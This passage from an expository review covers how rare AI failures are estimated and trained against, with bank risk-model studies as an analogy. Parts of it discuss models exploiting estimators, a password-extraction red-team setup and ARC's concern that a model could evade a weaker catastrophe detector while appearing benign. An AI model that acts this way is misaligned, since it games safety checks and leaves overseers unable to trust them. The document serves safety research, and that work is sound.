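The new method also had the best CVaR in every task, but Somavaji NS and colleagues define this figure using the critic's predicted distribution. It may therefore measure predicted risk and be only weak evidence about actual risk. An appendix checks the critic more directly by comparing its predicted distributions with simulated outcomes.

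One result suggests that violations may have become rarer but larger. For one robot, the method exceeded the limit far less often than the other methods did, but its average overshoot was 0.41, about twice theirs. The penalty was the same for small and large overshoots, so training did not directly discourage large ones. However, the formula for average overshoot, read literally, also counts distance below the limit. If it was applied that way, the high value could simply mean that the robot stayed well below the limit.

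### Quantile constraints

In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a policy to maximize reward while using a fitted tail to keep an extreme quantile of its total cost below a limit. Training also replays unusual experiences more often, including those with exceptionally high rewards, which gives successful strategies more influence than they have under the sampled CVaR gradient. They report fewer constraint violations during training than with the methods they compared, and prove an upper bound on the expected violation.

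A policy can satisfy a quantile constraint while its rarest costs grow, which is also a weakness of VaR. The fit starts at the average cost, although the limit theorems require a high threshold.

The treatment of old data could add another blind spot. To enlarge the sample of extreme costs, Gao and colleagues reuse runs from earlier policies. They multiply each old cost by the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This is a valid way to estimate an average, but it distorts a tail because it shrinks the cost of a failure when only its probability has fallen. If the new policy takes a dangerous action a thousandth as often, a cost of 1,000,000 enters the fit as 1,000.

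## Experiments on language models: rare failures estimated and trained against

The policies in those simulations could incur losses of many sizes. Safety tests of language models usually record only whether a response was harmful, so the developer has to estimate the probability of a harmful response. Estimating this probability is closely related to estimating CVaR. If every failure causes a loss of L, failures occur with a probability p below the tail fraction α, and no other outcome causes a loss, the CVaR is pL/α. An estimate of p that is ten times too low therefore makes the estimated CVaR ten times too low.

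Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so a kind of failure that never appears in evaluation can still occur many times in use.

### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the AI company Anthropic, starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's response to it shows a given behavior. A query that the model refused in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. For one specific response, a developer can calculate this probability exactly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), so the test measures risk even if no harmful response appears.

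The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above e^(−20), about 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a probability above e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The line therefore predicts that one query in 10,000 has a probability above e^(−5), or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above e^(−2.5), or 8%.

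In extreme-value theory terms, the method fits a tail to the scores with the shape parameter ξ fixed at zero. This removes the large uncertainty in ξ, but the forecast is wrong if the scores have a different kind of tail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For two Claude models and their base versions, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast the share of queries above a given elicitation probability and the chance of at least one harmful output. In a separate test, they forecast how often a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) would lead the model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

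The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, compared with a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of any harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

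Forecasts of the highest probability were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The line fit underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, and the normal fit in 72%. Jones and colleagues consider both methods biased, since an unbiased one would underestimate half the time. However, an overestimate is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

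The researchers also measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, counting any response that contained a key term for the substance. This measure is closer to the real risk than the probability of one exact sentence, but it takes much more compute. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

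One experiment used the forecast to choose whether a red team, which attacks a model to find its failures, should spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. This method chose the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Its accuracy was 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The other accuracy figures describe models that nobody had selected for a low forecast, so they are weak evidence about models chosen that way.

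The evaluation and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the deployment set was at most 1,000 times larger. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful queries to five small open models trained to refuse such requests, without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around this training). A separate model judged the answers. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

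| Model | Single answer from the likeliest tokens | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per query it gave them to more.

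With this many samples, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of queries for a model that never gives a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that. If its error rate was the same for every query and model, it cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000, so false alarms cannot explain most of the higher figures.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an unsafe version of each model. They made this version by activation steering, which takes the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adds a multiple of it to the activations as the model generates text. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the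 unsafe one.

The estimate is unbiased, but it varies greatly if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the unsafe model's probabilities with the original's, and let the original model finish answers that the unsafe one had begun. They set the strength of steering, the mixture and the switching point with an automatic search on 10% of the queries.

With 1,000 samples per query, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison cannot be used to check estimates of much smaller probabilities, because 10,000 ordinary samples would then usually contain no harmful answer.

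The method can still miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe model rarely gives. If the original model gives such an answer once in 1,000 samples and the unsafe model once in 10,000, a test with 1,000 samples from the unsafe model misses it about 90% of the time. In most of the remaining tests it appears once, with a weight of 10, which makes the estimate ten times too high. The estimate is therefore correct on average but usually too low.

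Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a query, without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They report that applying extreme-value theory to the estimates for a set of queries can predict average and worst-case harm on new queries.

Research on such estimates is recent. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman, Rose and colleagues (2026) propose a general procedure for defining a rare event, estimating its probability and studying what it looks like. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model rather than an unsafe one, and shifts effort during generation towards the more informative partial responses.

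### Probabilities as low as one in a billion

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimators on much rarer events. Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior without having to find an example of it.

The experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The task was to estimate, for each source, how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The chosen tokens ranked first with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never have found an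 example.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling to find inputs that produce the token. One changed the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, guided by the model's gradients. The other two estimators used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare event. The better of the two split the final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned about 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

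Their measure of error penalizes underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the error is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than the method that uses artificial pairs. The simplest extrapolation, which assumes a normal distribution, was barely better than using the same estimate for every token.

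Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the error infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who doesn't know any true probabilities could not make this adjustment. The task is also far simpler than detecting real misbehavior, since a single forbidden token would be easy to filter out.

### Why minimizing the estimate can amount to adversarial training

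Wu and Hilton ultimately want to reduce the probability of a rare failure by training the model so that the estimate of that probability is low. When the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it not to fail on them.

The estimate is the total weight of the failing inputs that the search found, divided by the number of inputs tried. Training can therefore lower the estimate only by stopping the model from failing on those inputs. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is already zero and training has nothing to correct.

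Suppose a model fails on one input in a million in a way that the search can find, and on one in ten million in a way that it can't. Training removes the first kind of failure, so the estimate falls to zero and the actual failure rate falls to one in ten million. The model is safer, although the estimate misses all the remaining risk. Exploitation in the strong sense would occur only if training also made the second kind of failure more common. Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others.

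Activation extrapolation gave worse results, but ARC is interested in it because it does not need an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training against such an estimate could in principle reduce failures that no search would find, though Wu and Hilton did not try it.

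### Where a forecast of the worst case goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, return to Jones and colleagues' line fit and divide its error into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term. (A remainder is small for smooth tails but can be large for power tails and for scores with an upper limit.)

The rank term usually makes the forecast too high, even when the tail has exactly the assumed shape. One cause is that the method fits the logarithm of the share to the score as if the score were exact. Random variation in the top ten scores makes the fitted line too flat, so inverting it to predict a score from a share gives scores that rise too quickly as the share shrinks.

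This error grows as the forecast extrapolates further. Schwarzer and Niekum measure it in units, where one unit is the rise in score that reduces the share of higher scores by a factor of e. With ten points, the forecast exceeds the true level by an average of 1.4 units when deployment is ten times the size of the evaluation set, 2.1 units at 100 times and 2.8 units at 1,000 times. In the earlier example, the true probability for one query in 100,000 was 8%. An error of 2.1 units in a forecast from 1,000 queries would produce an estimate of about 27%. Jones and colleagues likewise observed that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

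The curvature term reflects a bend in the tail. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The occupancy term is the danger for safety. It arises when a rare group of high-risk queries is missing from the evaluation set but present in deployment, as with an unsampled failure mode. If the group makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance of this with M evaluation queries and N deployment queries is

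(1 − ε)^M · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, ε is about 0.0015, M is 96 and N is 1,920, so the chance is about 82%. The forecast then depends only on ordinary queries. Fitting more points or using a generalized Pareto tail would not help, because neither adds information about the missing group. Correcting the forecast by its average past error removes only the average shortfall.

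They also applied the line fit to several scores computed from real chatbot conversations, using 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. The average error ranged from 0.66 units too low to 2.46 units too high, depending on the score, so a single correction would not suit every measure of risk. Some of the overestimates seem to have occurred because the scores approached an upper limit, but a straight line continues past it.

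### Training a model to have predictable failures

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast accurate. They divide a pool of prompts into a small evaluation set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the evaluation set, and compare its predictions with the actual high scores in the deployment set. They then train the model to reduce the squared differences, which they call the forecastability loss.

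This loss penalizes the size of the risk gap, not the risk itself. Because the line usually overpredicts, training can reduce the loss by raising the probability of the model's worst failures until it matches the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the plain version of the loss often worsened many of the risk scores.

In one example, a model had instructions to keep a password secret, and the risk was the probability that it would reveal the password. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a probability of about 35%, while the actual figure was 93%. After training with the plain loss, the forecast was 97.8% and the actual figure 98.3%, so the forecast was much more accurate, but the model was more likely to reveal the password.

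Training also exploited a fixed division of the prompts into evaluation and deployment sets. It raised the scores of the particular evaluation prompts, which raised the line, but left the scores of the deployment prompts unchanged. The loss fell on the training data but was orders of magnitude higher on held-out data. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by randomly redividing the pool of prompts at every step.

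To stop training from making failures worse, they added a gradient mask. A deployment prompt affects the update only if the line underpredicts its risk, because correcting that error means lowering the risk. An evaluation prompt affects the update only if lowering its score would reduce the loss, which they determine by calculating how a change in the score would move the line. A separate penalty discourages large changes in the model's other behavior.

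The mask does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it may lower the worst deployment scores by different amounts for different passwords while the line barely moves, and a simple correction cannot remove such uneven errors. The mask also does not remove the rank term, which depends on the estimator. Because it works prompt by prompt, it does not directly protect prompts outside the training pool. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that lowers the risk of one could raise the risk of another, even if the mask has removed the second prompt's own contribution.

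Schwarzer and Niekum tested the masked version in two experiments. The first was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. About 0.3% of the prompts were adversarial strings that a search algorithm had optimized to extract the password. Each evaluation set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891, so the adversarial strings usually appeared in the deployment set but not in the evaluation set. Training used 33 passwords and testing used seven others.

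The second was an 8-by-8 gridworld, in which a policy had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% were full of them. The risk score was the policy's expected regret, the average amount by which its return fell short of the best possible.

The table shows the factor by which the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell, relative to the original model. Direct training lowers the risk scores, and calibration corrects the forecast with a formula fitted to past errors.

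| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 20 | 6 |
| Direct training | under 20 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

Actual risk fell too. In the password game, both forecastability training and direct training reduced the worst leak probability by a factor of about 10^40, but forecastability training changed the model's behavior on ordinary conversations less than 1/100 as much. In the gridworld, forecastability training reduced the worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training, and raised the average return by 27%.

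The forecasting benefit was much smaller for a larger model. With Qwen3-8B, the squared error fell by a factor of only 1.4, or 1.65 with calibration, in three training runs. Qwen3-8B was easier to forecast than the small model before training, but its error after training was larger.

These experiments show that training can reduce a rare failure that the training pool contains, even when a small evaluation set would miss it. They do not test a failure absent from the pool, because the test used new passwords with the same method of attack. The risk score also covers only the next token, so a model that revealed the password one token later, or spelled it out, would get a near-zero leak probability.

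### The Alignment Research Center's plan

ARC hopes to train powerful AI systems directly against an estimated probability of catastrophe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a researcher there who does not claim to speak for the whole organization, describes the steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the model.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behavior.
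3. Combine the estimator with a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it never assumes unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. It should work from the model's internal structure, without needing any examples of a catastrophe.

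ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−40), far too small to measure by sampling.

The estimate depends on that independence. If training made each feature half as common but made all twenty activate together, the estimate would fall to about 10^(−46), while the actual probability would be 1 in 200. That would be exploitation in the strong sense, although no experiment has tested whether training would do it. ARC describes a related error in a network that computes the same unpredictable bit twice and checks whether the results match. The network always outputs 1, but an estimator that models one layer at a time treats the two results as independent coin flips and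 gives an output of 1 a probability of one half.

ARC proposes making the estimator account for such shared structure, but this is still mostly a research program. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network more efficiently than sampling, but its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights. Training selects weights that are far from random, and training against the estimate would favor weights for which the estimate is too low. The researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using a model's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag".

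Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide its workings in this way, an estimator given only the finished model would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to observe the structure as it forms during training.

### The catastrophe detector

The plan also needs a catastrophe detector, which decides whether an action would cause large-scale harm. ARC's default idea is to use a weaker, trusted AI system with extra time and tools. The estimator then estimates the probability that the detector flags the model's action. Training can lower that probability by making catastrophes rarer or by making them harder to recognize, so both the estimator and the detector must withstand optimization. Training directly against the detector would also require a robust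 detector, so using an estimator adds a second component that could fail.

One reply is that even a very unreliable detector can be useful. If it flags at least one in a million of every kind of catastrophe, the actual rate is at most a million times the flagged rate. Training the model until the flagged rate is 10^(−18) would therefore keep the actual rate at or below 10^(−12). Sampling could not measure a flagged rate that low, but a good mechanistic estimator might. The plan would also reduce the risk before deployment, which matters because a monitor that blocks dangerous actions during use helps little when no safe alternative exists.

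The one-in-a-million minimum detection rate has to hold after training as well as before. If training reduces the detection rate for some kind of catastrophe from one in a million to one in a billion, the flagged rate falls a thousandfold with no improvement in safety. ARC acknowledges that if a weaker detector cannot recognize certain catastrophic actions, and the model has learned this, the model could act catastrophically while appearing benign.

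Its proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions the model chose because they would look harmless. In 2024, ARC thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than at defining catastrophe, so it gave the detector lower priority. The researcher's later post says that anomaly detection has mostly been set aside and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work.

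## Observation in the field: banks, lenders and their risk models

Since the late 1990s, banks have had an incentive to produce low estimates of their own risk. International rules drawn up by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, let large banks estimate the risk of their trades with their own models. Since 2007, banks have been able to do the same for loans. The lower the estimate, the less equity capital a bank must hold, and equity is an expensive way to fund a bank. A powerful AI system trained to minimize an estimated probability of catastrophe would have a similar incentive, though nobody has yet trained one that way.

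Researchers cannot observe a bank's actual tail risk, so they compare the bank's estimates with what they can observe, such as later losses or another bank's estimate for the same borrower.

### Trading risk when capital is scarce

Under the rules before and during the 2008 crisis, a bank's capital requirement for trading was at least three times its ten-day VaR at α = 0.01. Supervisors checked the model by counting breaches, the days on which the trading loss exceeded the one-day VaR. Up to four breaches in a year put a bank in the green zone, with no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where it had to defend its model and the multiplier rose above three. Ten or more put it in the red zone, with a multiplier of four.

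A bank that understates its VaR can hold less capital immediately and faces a penalty later, if at all. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks understate VaR more when capital is scarce. It used VaR figures and breach counts from the filings of 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe for 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations.

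Breaches, the days when a bank's losses exceed its VaR, are a better test of a model than the VaR itself. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so with an accurate model it should still have breaches on one day in 100, or 0.63 per quarter of 63 trading days. The models were too cautious in calm years, with an average of 0.09 breaches per quarter in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, and far too optimistic in the crisis, with 1.52 in 2007–2009. These errors largely offset each other, so the average for the whole period, 0.54, looks accurate.

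Begley and colleagues mainly compare each bank's weaker and stronger quarters, after removing changes that affected all banks at once. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If returns are normally distributed, 1.8 breaches in 63 days imply a reported VaR of 1.90 standard deviations instead of 2.33, which is 18% too low.

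The main rival explanation is that some banks had outdated models, and the crisis hit those banks' capital and models at the same time. Begley and colleagues find that their result holds when they leave out 2007, when the models had the least time to adjust, and when they control for a bank's recent breaches. At banks with little capital, reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility, which suggests that these banks were using their discretion over the model's inputs, although this finding is statistically weak.

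Begley and colleagues' most direct reply uses the penalty zones. A bank with three or fewer breaches in the past three quarters can expect to stay in the green zone, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to eight expects extra scrutiny anyway, so it loses less from another breach. The second group averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for the first. Breaches would also cluster in this way if bad models stayed bad, but they found no similar jump at other thresholds. However, the second group contains only 24 observations.

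The result also depends on data from the crisis. Without the quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the estimated effect of equity is indistinguishable from zero once the comparison is within banks and within quarters. Banks had the most reason to understate risk during the crisis, but models built in good faith were also most likely to fail then.

The penalty does little to deter a bank that understates its risk briefly. If returns are normally distributed and the reported VaR is 20% too low, losses exceed it on about 3.1% of days. A bank that reports such a VaR for a whole year has only about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone. If it does so for only one quarter and has no breaches in the other three, the chance is about 95%.

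This failure differs from the shortcut controller's. The bank lowers its perceived risk by changing the estimate, and it may hold the same trades it would have held anyway. A breach count also doesn't measure the size of the losses, so the study cannot show whether they moved further into the tail.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans allow a cleaner comparison, because several banks often lend to the same company and each must estimate that company's probability of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loan syndicates, in which a group of banks shares one loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the other members of the same syndicate, so differences between borrowers cannot explain the result.

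The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, so a permanent lack of modeling skill would not explain it. The link was also stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Understating the risk of a large or risky loan saves more capital, and an outsider would find it harder to challenge the estimate for an opaque one.

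Plosser and Santos also checked how well each bank's estimates explained the prices of the loans. They found that the estimates of low-capital banks explained less, so those estimates were less informative as well as too low. If every low-capital bank had multiplied its estimates by 0.8, a supervisor could have corrected the bias by dividing by 0.8, but rescaling cannot add the missing information.

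### German loans before and after a change in the rules

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) used a change in German rules to compare default probability estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement with estimates that did not. From 2007, banks could base the capital requirement for a loan on their own estimate of the borrower's default probability, but supervisors first had to approve the model for each portfolio, which took years. In the meantime, the same bank had some loans under the new approach and others under the standard approach, where the requirement was fixed, and it reported default probabilities for both.

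The data come from the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012 and cover the 45 banks that adopted the new approach. Under the standard approach, reported default probabilities averaged 2.6%, and actual default rates were between 1.9% and 2.6% a year. Under the new approach, reported probabilities averaged 1.8%, but actual default rates were between 2.1% and 3.0%. These reported probabilities were too low in all five years, including the recovery after 2009, so an unexpected recession cannot be the whole explanation.

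The strongest comparison uses companies that borrowed from two banks in the same year, with one loan under each approach. Both banks estimated the same quantity, but only one could hold less capital by reporting a low number, and its estimate was 22% to 29% lower.

Behn and colleagues also divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported default probability. The capital requirement rises steeply at low default probabilities and then levels off, so understating the probability saves the most capital on loans that appear very safe. The last two columns show the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending.

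| Reported default probability | Actual default rate divided by reported | Capital required | Capital if reports had matched actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Sorting loans by their estimates would produce part of this pattern even if every bank were honest, because loans whose estimates happened to be too low tend to end up in the lowest group. But honest errors would also make the estimates in the highest group too high on average, and the banks' estimates for that group were too low as well. If the banks' reports had matched actual defaults, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital.

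When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the reported default probabilities for existing borrowers hardly changed, so the understatement did not come from banks revising old estimates downwards. Under the new approach, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated default by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference.

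Behn and colleagues consider whether selection bias could explain the low risk estimates. If the most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the loan, only its estimate enters the register, so the recorded estimates are too low even if no bank deliberately lowered its own. The capital rule strengthens this effect, because a low estimate makes the loan cheaper for the bank to fund.

Interest rates suggest that optimism is not the full explanation. A bank that won loans through optimism should charge less for them, but rates averaged 8.8% under the new approach and 7.9% under the standard one. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks knew the loans were risky, but do not rule out that some of the understatement was unconscious. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only about 11,800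 of several hundred thousand yearly loan observations.

The reform changed who received loans as well as the risk estimates banks reported. Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, with the largest increases for companies with low reported default probabilities. Regulators had intended this, but it moved money towards the loans whose risk the models understated most. The study leaves open whether total risk in the banking system rose.

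### Lenders who stopped gathering information

In the years before 2007, American lenders sold a growing share of their subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) to investors, a practice called securitization. The investors saw what economists call hard information, which is recorded facts such as a credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They did not see soft information, which a loan officer might learn from an interview, such as whether the borrower was about to lose a job.

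*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that securitization changed what a good credit score meant. Soft information costs money to gather, but a lender that keeps its loans benefits from gathering it because it avoids bad borrowers. If the lender sells the loans instead, the price depends only on the recorded facts, so it has no reason to look further.

Suppose that 100 applicants have the same credit score, and that 80 of them each have a 5% chance of defaulting and the other 20 each have a 40% chance. A lender that interviews them turns away the 20, so borrowers with this score default 5% of the time, and a model fitted to the lender's records predicts 5%. Once the lender stops interviewing, all 100 get loans and 12% default. The model still predicts 5%, because the applicants' credit scores have not changed.

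The study used securitized subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006. If lenders were abandoning soft information, interest rates should have depended increasingly on the recorded facts. The 2009 version of the study reports that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000, when securitization was less common, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitization increased. The error was largest where soft information matters most, among borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of the house, or little documentation of their income. They also fitted a model to the earliest low-documentation loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. This second model's average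 error was close to zero, so the first model did not fail simply because it was predicting new loans.

Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, seem to account for only part of the model's error. The model already underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2001–2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues refitted it with more recent data and added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, about half of the error remained. Securitization is unlikely to be the only cause of such failures, since other models have failed when private firms securitized almost no mortgages. Some of the losses also came from misjudgment. Before the crisis, analysts generally understood that a large fall in house prices would be disastrous, but they thought it improbable.

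Of the field studies, this one is the closest to exploitation in the strong sense, because it includes the mechanism that the definition requires. The lenders were paid for loans that looked safe on the recorded facts, and they stopped an activity that had kept the unrecorded risk low. The estimate stayed the same while the actual default rate rose. More loans from the earlier period would not have corrected the estimate, since the error came from the lenders' later behavior. In the German study, by contrast, much of the gap could come from the reported number itself.

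The lenders still differ from the shortcut controller in some ways. Default is common among subprime borrowers, so the problem showed up in the later loans within a few years, whereas the controller's failures could stay hidden for much longer. The lenders were also maximizing the price of their loans rather than minimizing an estimate of CVaR. And they could exploit a blind spot without searching for one, just by no longer paying for information that had stopped earning them anything.

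### JPMorgan's "London Whale"

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London had built positions so large that one trader became known as the London Whale. The bank and a US Senate subcommittee each published a report on the loss in 2013.

In January 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit. At the end of that month, the bank replaced the office's VaR model, which cut the reported figure by about half and brought the office back under its limit. By the end of March, the traders had roughly tripled the net size of the portfolio. In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

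The bank's investigation found that the new model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, while the faulty formula gives 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved the measured volatility, which lowered the VaR.

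The formula was a mistake, and neither investigation concluded that anyone had introduced it deliberately. But the office did exploit the lower figure. It had pressed for a new model while it was over its limit, and it used the room the new model created under that limit to take larger positions.

Selection may also have contributed to the mistake. Someone would probably have looked for the cause of an error that doubled the VaR, because it would have put the office further over its limit, but an error that halved the VaR solved the office's problem with the limit. When people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, the models that stay in use tend to underestimate risk, even if the original errors were random.

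VaR covers one day of trading, so even a correct VaR would not have forecast the loss, which built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly.

### The regulatory response

The Basel Committee's revised rules for trading replace VaR at α = 0.01 with expected shortfall, or CVaR, at α = 0.025. For normally distributed losses the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly for portfolios with heavier tails. The optimal positions under VaR place unlimited losses just beyond the quantile, and expected shortfall removes the incentive to do this. But the worst 2.5% of a 250-day year is about six days, so a loss absent from the data still does not affect the estimate.

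The rules address this in part by requiring a separate capital charge for risks with too few observed prices to model. A lack of data on these risks therefore raises a bank's capital requirement instead of lowering it, but the charge covers only risks that someone has identified.

Backtesting still counts breaches of VaR, but now for each trading desk as well as for the whole bank, which makes it harder to hide one desk's bad model behind a good bank-wide result. The count still doesn't measure the size of each loss, so a model can pass the test while badly understating the expected shortfall that sets the capital requirement.

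For loans, the main change is the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give, whatever its models estimate. Behn and colleagues see their findings as supporting such limits on banks' discretion. Under the standard approach, an unsecured German corporate loan of €100 required €8 of capital. For a bank that held only such loans, the floor would be €5.80. This is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest-looking group of loans, and far above the €1.90 that banks' models gave.

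The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so a low estimate for one loan can still save capital if the requirement for other assets is high enough. Once the floor binds, a bank can also replace a safe loan with a riskier one in the same standard category without needing more capital, and the riskier loan pays more interest. Regulators had introduced model-based requirements partly to remove this incentive.

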